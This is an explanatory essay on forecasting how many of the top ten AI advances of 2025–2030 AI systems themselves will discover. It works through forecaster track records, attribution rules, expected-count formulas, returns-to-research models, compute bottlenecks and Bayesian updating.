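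Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They had reached 94% by September 2026. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

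AI systems also soon matched or approached the expert panel's forecasts. Soon after the fourth survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a recent set of LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems, which was the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030. One reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 needed to solve five. In the eighth survey, experts and superforecasters expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In earlier research, the Institute found that both groups had underestimated progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks.

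A group that expected faster AI progress made much more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, forecast what would happen in 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The last column of the table shows the actual improvement divided by the improvement the median forecaster expected, so a value above 1 means progress was faster than forecast.

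| Benchmark | Score at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Actual score | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |

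The middle value is 1.06, which is close to perfect. But this accuracy is little help in judging forecasts of automation dates, because respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them later. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about automation because they interpret the scores differently. RE-Bench, for example, is supposed to track AI research, but Epoch AI points out that its tasks give quick, clear feedback, unlike real projects with millions of lines of code.

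The same people did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory, and they erred in both directions. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

*AI 2027* is the most prominent forecast to have predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. One participant in a discussion on Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, noted that by the group's own estimate the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that benchmark scores and data-centre construction had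 raised the overall figure. Yet in November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

A company's research process changes slowly, so it probably did not go from far behind to well ahead so smoothly. Part of the swing must come from the difficulty of measuring the speed-up. Kokotajlo's forecasts have also moved back and forth. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. Around the start of 2026, he expected the automation of coding, which should come before the intelligence explosion, only in late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that date to mid-2028. These revisions are a reason to expect more of them, though changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice.

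### How far to correct a forecast

Some groups have predicted advances too late and others too early, so the right correction depends on whose forecast it is. One way to compare their errors is by the ratio of the expected wait to the actual wait. Todd expected AI systems to take about five years to come close to a perfect score on FrontierMath, but they took 13 months, so he overestimated the wait by a factor of four or five. Events in *AI 2027* took 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as predicted, and those that company leaders predicted took one to three times as long.

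The size of the correction can greatly change the expected count. Suppose an expert said at the end of 2026 that AI systems would start to supply the decisive ideas in eight years. Dividing the wait by four moves the date to the end of 2028, which gives an expected count of 3 in the simple calculation at the start of this section. Dividing it by two moves the date to the end of 2030, which gives zero.

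Dividing by four would overcorrect, partly because only some forecasts can be scored so far. By October 2026, a forecast for 2030 could already have proved too slow, as happened with FrontierMath, but it could not yet have proved too fast. An early review will therefore find more forecasts that were too slow, even if both errors are equally common. Forecasters have also learned from their mistakes. Todd says he had corrected his by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards, so dividing his newer forecasts by four would correct the same error twice.

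A more basic problem is that most of the large errors concern benchmarks, which do not measure discovery. An AI system can go from 2% to 94% on FrontierMath without ever choosing which problem to work on. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were strong at engineering, but they gave up on their best hypotheses within hours. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters predicted no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right.

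The best argument for a large correction comes from mathematics. Todd's forecasts there were too low partly because he expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, which turned out to be small. Someone who now expects a wide gap between improving a score and finding a new research direction could be making the same mistake. But the problems in mathematics had already been posed, so this is only a reason to take the possibility seriously.

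A reasonable compromise is to halve the wait in forecasts from the panel and similar groups, and to lengthen it by about 40% in the most bullish forecasts, in line with the record of *AI 2027*. If the AI Futures Project's central date is mid-2027, the 40% adjustment moves it to about October 2027. OpenAI's target of March 2028 needs a wider range, from that month to September 2030. The target was 15 months away in December 2026, and the record of company leaders suggests that the wait could be up to three times as long.

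If the bullish and cautious groups are given similar weight, the chance that AI systems will regularly supply the decisive ideas at a leading company is roughly 20% by the end of 2027, 40% by the end of 2028 and 55% by the end of 2030. These figures are a judgement, and a forecaster who trusts METR's estimate more could easily add 15 points to each. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown, so a slowdown would lower the figures.

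## Calculating a forecast from zero to ten

A forecaster who has chosen a list, an attribution rule and a set of dates can combine them into an expected count. This is the average count over all the futures the forecaster thinks possible, so it may not be a whole number.

### The formula

Each year supplies some of the ten advances, and AI systems discover some fraction of those:

expected count = 10 × the sum over years of (that year's share of the top-ten list × the AI share of that year's advances)

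If a quarter of the ten advances come from 2028 and AI systems discover 60% of those, 2028 adds 10 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 1.5 to the count.

The table applies the formula to 2025–2029, using only illustrative inputs. The last three columns give each year a relative weight. A year's share of the list is its weight divided by the column's total.

| Year | AI share | Equal years | Research speeds up | Judges favour older advances |
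|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2026 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2027 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2028 | 0.6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2029 | 0.8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Expected count | | 3.6 | 5.9 | 2.3 |

If each year counts equally, the forecast is 10 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.8)/5 = 3.6. If research speeds up, it is 10 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.6 + 2.4 + 6.4)/16 = 5.9. If the judges favour older advances, it is 10 × (0 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.8)/10 = 2.3.

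The AI systems are equally good in all three columns, which differ only in the timing of the listed advances. Research could also speed up while recognition lag makes the judges favour older work. In that case, multiplying the two sets of weights gives combined weights of 3, 3, 4, 4 and 8, and a count of 4.7.

### A stricter rule and a sixth year

Those AI shares assume the middle rule, which credits whoever supplied the decisive idea. Under the strict rule, which requires an AI system to do everything after a general instruction, they might be 0, 0, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4. Under the lenient rule, which requires only that the advance would have come much later without AI, they might be 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 1 and 1. For 2030, the illustration uses 0.5 for the strict rule, 0.9 for the middle rule and 1 for the lenient rule. The year 2030 has a weight of 16 if research keeps speeding up and 1 otherwise.

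| Rule and period | Equal years | Research speeds up | Judges favour older advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, to 2029 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Strict, to 2030 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Middle, to 2029 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| Middle, to 2030 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| Lenient, to 2029 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| Lenient, to 2030 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 5.5 |

Including 2030 raises every figure, because AI systems' share of the discoveries is highest that year. The increase is largest when research speeds up, since half the advances on the list then come from 2030.

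### Returns to research

The speeding-up weights assume that the field moves eight times as fast in 2029 as in 2025. The usual argument for a speed-up of that size is that AI systems will improve the software they run on. Whether this feedback lasts depends on the returns to research, which economists write as r.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) defines the returns to research input, r, so that doubling the input multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If r is 2, efficiency quadruples with each doubling, and if r is 0.5, it grows by only 41%.

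Suppose AI systems do all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. If r is 1, doubling the research doubles efficiency, which allows the next doubling of research, and progress continues at a steady rate. Each doubling comes sooner than the last if r is above 1, but takes longer if r is below 1, so the speed-up fades.

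In the standard model, dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is software efficiency and E is research effort. The larger β is, the faster new ideas become harder to find. A smaller λ means researchers working at the same time duplicate more of each other's work. After full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

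Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan, Winter and colleagues average the results across these three areas, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

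If each step takes 76% as long as the one before, starting at 4.5 months, infinitely many steps take less than 19 months in total. The model therefore predicts infinite progress about two months after the tenfold speed-up. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that this is impossible, because chips have a maximum speed and researchers must solve some problems in sequence. The model can support a forecast of a large, temporary speed-up, but not a precise forecast of the pace in 2029.

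The estimates of r are also weak. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort, which misses ideas that one area borrows from another. Their 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two areas extend well below 1. They suggest a second method, based on how fast OpenAI's staff, computing power and software efficiency grew. Their figures imply that inputs grew at about 1.15 a year on a logarithmic scale and efficiency at 1.1, which gives an r of about 0.96.

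In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI systems can do from their efficiency, which is how much of that work they do with a given amount of compute. The standard model combines the two. Both have to improve fast enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for the share of tasks but only 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency. Both improve fast enough in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability because the simulations reflect only the spread of the published evidence.

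### What could slow the feedback

Diminishing returns are already part of r, through β. Researchers can remove duplicated text from the training data only once, for example, and then have to look for a harder improvement. The usual estimates of r mostly leave out the other main frictions, which are experiment compute, long training runs and tasks that are hard to automate.

Compute for experiments has attracted the most research because software improvements don't add chips. A company with millions of automated researchers will still speed up greatly if extra thinking can replace experiments; otherwise, most of those researchers will be waiting for chips.

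Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ. When σ is above 1, more researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. When it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress no matter how many researchers there are. At 0, researchers and compute are useful only in a fixed ratio, like cars and drivers.

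Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their compute per employee as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their data cover 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. The companies bought much more compute per employee, which gave a σ of 2.58. But larger models may also need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close to the size of the largest models, instead of raw compute, σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

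Compute is hardly an obstacle in one version of the model and decisive in the other, and the data are too poor to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If the ratio changed over the years, both values of σ could be wrong.

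Ho and Whitfill offer a middle case, in which a lack of compute slows research without stopping it. They estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so adding researchers alone gives only a third of the usual return. This cuts all their estimates of r to below 1, including the one for language models, which falls from 1.9 to about 0.6.

Tasks that are hard to automate also limit the speed-up. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. In the simplest case, tasks are done one after another and AI systems do their part instantly. If people still do a quarter of the original work, the project goes four times as fast, however much the AI systems improve. An eightfold speed-up would require AI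 systems to take over at least seven-eighths of the work.

Cunningham and colleagues expect a related problem, in which AI systems improve some parts of training much more than others and cause a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training needs two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI systems reduce one of them by a factor of 100, to 0.5 units. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Further work on that process can save at most another 0.5 units, so progress stalls until someone improves the other one. A spurt like this could put two or three machine discoveries on the top-ten list in one year and none in the next.

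Long training runs are the simplest friction. If a run takes three months, a company can complete only four in a row each year, even if its automated researchers plan each one in an afternoon. Companies could get around this by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but Chan, Winter and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go.

### How steep the weights should be

The weights require only that the field go eight times as fast for a year or two, not that there be an intelligence explosion. This could happen even if r is below 1 and the speed-up later fades. In Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one commonly used formula for a moderate compute bottleneck implies that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That limit rules out endless acceleration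 but easily allows an eightfold speed-up.

Current evidence supports a smaller effect. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's best public models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If its staff are right that AI makes them four times as productive, each point made them about 9% more productive, since 1.09^16 is about 4. The true figure is probably lower, because the staff are likely to be overestimating the gain. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing.

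Public records of algorithmic progress show even less. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracked seven measures, including the strength of a chess engine and the training time of a small language model called nanoGPT. None had clearly sped up by August 2026. Training nanoGPT had become about 700 times faster since 2019, but contributors had credited AI with only five of the improvements, which made up a fairly small share of the gain. Over the same months, reports of software security flaws rose sharply. Reports for OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, rose from six in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, so the nanoGPT record is only moderate evidence against a speed-up inside them.

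Progress can also speed up without automated researchers. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes the acceleration it found to reasoning models, which people invented. A similar human discovery in 2028 would give later years more weight without raising the AI share.

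Weights of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 are therefore easier to defend than 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Under the first set, the pace doubles by 2027, roughly in line with METR's estimate for Anthropic, and then levels off at three times the old rate. With the illustrative AI shares from the first table, these weights give an expected count of 4.9.

### Why the ten advances are not independent

The easiest way to get from an expected count to the probability of each possible count is to treat the ten advances as independent. If AI systems have a 45.5% chance of discovering each one, the expected count is 4.55 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is √(10 × 0.455 × 0.545), or about 1.6. The probability of a count of zero or one would then be only 2%.

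That is much too confident, because the advances share causes. If agents learn to choose good research directions in 2027, they will probably contribute to many of the later advances, and if they don't, they will probably miss nearly all of them. The judges will also apply one attribution rule to the whole list, so a strict reading of it would lower the chance for all ten at once.

A forecaster can allow for this by imagining a few different futures and treating the advances as independent only within each. The probabilities and shares here are illustrations:

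- AI systems take over most of the search for ideas: probability 0.40, discovery share 0.80.
- AI systems find many useful methods, but people find most of the important ones: probability 0.35, discovery share 0.35.
- People keep having nearly all the important ideas: probability 0.25, discovery share 0.05.

The expected count is 10 × (0.40 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.05) = 4.55, the same as before. Chance within each future contributes 1.6 on average to the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and the differences between the futures contribute 9.2. The total is 10.8, so the standard deviation is 3.3, about twice what it would be if the advances were independent.

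| Count | Ten independent advances | Three futures |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 2% | 26% |
| 2–4 | 47% | 26% |
| 5–7 | 48% | 21% |
| 8–10 | 3% | 27% |

We can also express the difference as a correlation. If ρ is the correlation between any two advances and p is the chance that AI discovers each one, the variance is 10 × p × (1 − p) × (1 + 9ρ). The three futures imply a ρ of 0.37. Because each advance is correlated with nine others, even a ρ of 0.1 would nearly double the variance.

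The three futures give a median of 4 and quartiles of 1 and 8. In November 2024, the 19 forecasters on Metaculus had a median of 3.84 and quartiles of 1.35 and 7.74, so the two distributions have almost the same shape, with the probability concentrated towards the ends. A single forecaster with a consistent view could therefore produce a distribution as wide as theirs, although disagreement among the 19 could also explain the width. The match isn't evidence for the three illustrative probabilities, since many other combinations would fit equally well.

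### A forecast based on dates

Under the middle rule, a probability of 0.40 is too high for the first of the three futures, which requires a discovery share of 0.80. Suppose AI systems discover none of the advances until they start to supply the decisive ideas, and 90% of them after that change. To reach a share of 0.80, 89% of the advances on the list would have to come after the change. If progress is steady from 2025 to 2030, the change must have happened by about September 2025, and there is no sign that it did. If the change came at the start of 2028, the field would have to move eight times as fast from then on to reach the same share.

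A better forecast starts from the chances already estimated that AI systems will regularly supply the decisive ideas at a leading company: 20% by the end of 2027, 40% by the end of 2028 and 55% by the end of 2030. The table places each possible date for this change near the middle of its interval. The assumed share of advances discovered by AI systems is zero in 2025, one in ten from 2026 until the change, and nine in ten afterwards. The one in ten allows for data filters and similar methods that could reach the lower half of the list. The pace of research stays steady in one column and triples after the change in the other.

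| When AI systems start to supply the ideas | Probability | Count if the pace is steady | Count if the pace triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | 20% | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| Mid-2028 | 20% | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| End of 2029 | 15% | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| After 2030 | 45% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Weighted average | | 2.6 | 3.7 |

If the change comes in mid-2028 and the pace is steady, the forecast is 10 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.45 + 0.9 + 0.9)/6 = 4.2, where 0.05 and 0.45 cover the first and second halves of 2028.

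The two columns should get roughly equal weight because participants in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) disagreed about whether AI systems able to replace human researchers would triple the pace. Averaging the columns gives an expected count of 3.2. If the advances are independent within each row and column, there is about a 20% chance of a count of zero, just over a 50% chance of two or fewer, a 41% chance of four or more, and an 8% chance of eight or more.

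This forecast lies between the two starting points. The record of 2017–2024 alone gave a 52% chance of zero and a 4% chance of four or more, while the Metaculus forecasters put the chance of four or more at about 50%. The calculation leaves out recognition lag, which would lower the count, and assumes that the judges use the middle rule and include 2030.

### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time shows where more research would help. The table starts from the simplest case, which treats the years 2025–2029 as equal, uses the middle rule, and gives a count of 3.6.

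| What changes | Lowest count | Highest count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution rule: strict or lenient | 1.3 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| Year weights: older advances favoured, or research speeds up | 2.3 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| AI shares from 2027 on arrive a year later or a year earlier | 2.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Period: to 2029 or to 2030 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| AI share in 2029: 0.6 or 1 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

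The attribution rule matters most, and it is the easiest uncertainty to remove because Metaculus could specify the rule in a paragraph. The year weights matter second most. They depend on the pace of research and the habits of judges, and publishing the list two or three years after the period ends would reduce the effect of those habits.

Which inputs matter most in such a table depends on the ranges chosen for them. If the AI shares could arrive three years late instead of one, timing would affect the forecast more than the year weights do. Changing one input at a time also misses the effect of combinations. The strict rule combined with judges who favour older advances gives a forecast of 0.7, and the lenient rule combined with faster research gives 8.8.

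Tadepalli uses a more thorough method, varying all the inputs at once and measuring how much of the uncertainty would disappear if one of them were known. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration sustains itself, and knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. A forecaster could do the same for the count out of ten with a spreadsheet and a few thousand random draws.

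The forecast based on dates depends most on the chance of an early change. A forecaster who gives more weight to METR's estimate for Anthropic might add 15 percentage points to the chance of a change by each date. That would raise the expected count from 3.2 to 4.0.

### Common mistakes

- Using the task share, such as the fraction of code that AI systems write, as the AI share.
- Applying the last year's AI share to the whole period. In the first table, this would give 8 instead of 3.6.
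- Assuming that faster research leaves room for more discoveries on the list. It always has ten places, so a speed-up raises the count only by moving more of those places into years when AI systems discover a larger share.
- Changing the attribution rule halfway through, for example by estimating the AI share with the lenient rule and then comparing the result with a count under the strict one.
- Reporting only the average. In the three illustrative futures the expected count is 4.55, but the chance of exactly four or exactly five is only 15%.
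- Counting the same evidence twice. METR's estimate for Anthropic already affects the dates, so a forecaster who raises the count again because of it gives it too much weight.

### Updating the forecast

Bayes' rule shows how far a new piece of evidence should move a forecast. For each possible future, the forecaster multiplies its current probability by the chance of seeing the evidence in that future. The forecaster then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

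Suppose a forecaster held the three illustrative probabilities before November 2026, when Cotra, Denain and Cunningham reported the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss. We might expect such an acceleration if AI systems had begun to find important methods, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together.

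The ordinary explanation is plausible, so the evidence should be only slightly more likely in futures where AI systems discover more. The illustration uses 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 as the chances of seeing the evidence, with the highest chance in the futures where AI systems discover the most.

| Future | Probability before | Chance of the evidence | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems find most of the ideas | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.47 |
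| AI systems find some of them | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.34 |
| People find nearly all of them | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.19 |

The products add up to 0.515, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The expected count rises only from 4.55 to 5.0 after a sevenfold acceleration, because the size of the acceleration matters less than how well it distinguishes between the futures.

METR found that public algorithmic records had not clearly sped up, which is evidence in the other direction. If the probability of that finding is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in the three futures, the expected count returns to 4.5. The two updates give the same result in either order.

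Direct evidence about who had an idea would change the forecast much more. Suppose a company published verifiable logs showing that an AI system had invented a major training method used in a leading model. If the chances of seeing this by the end of 2027 were 0.5, 0.15 and 0.02, the same calculation would raise the count from 4.55 to 6.9. If no such case appeared by then, the calculation would use the remaining chances of 0.5, 0.85 and 0.98, and the count would fall to 3.7.
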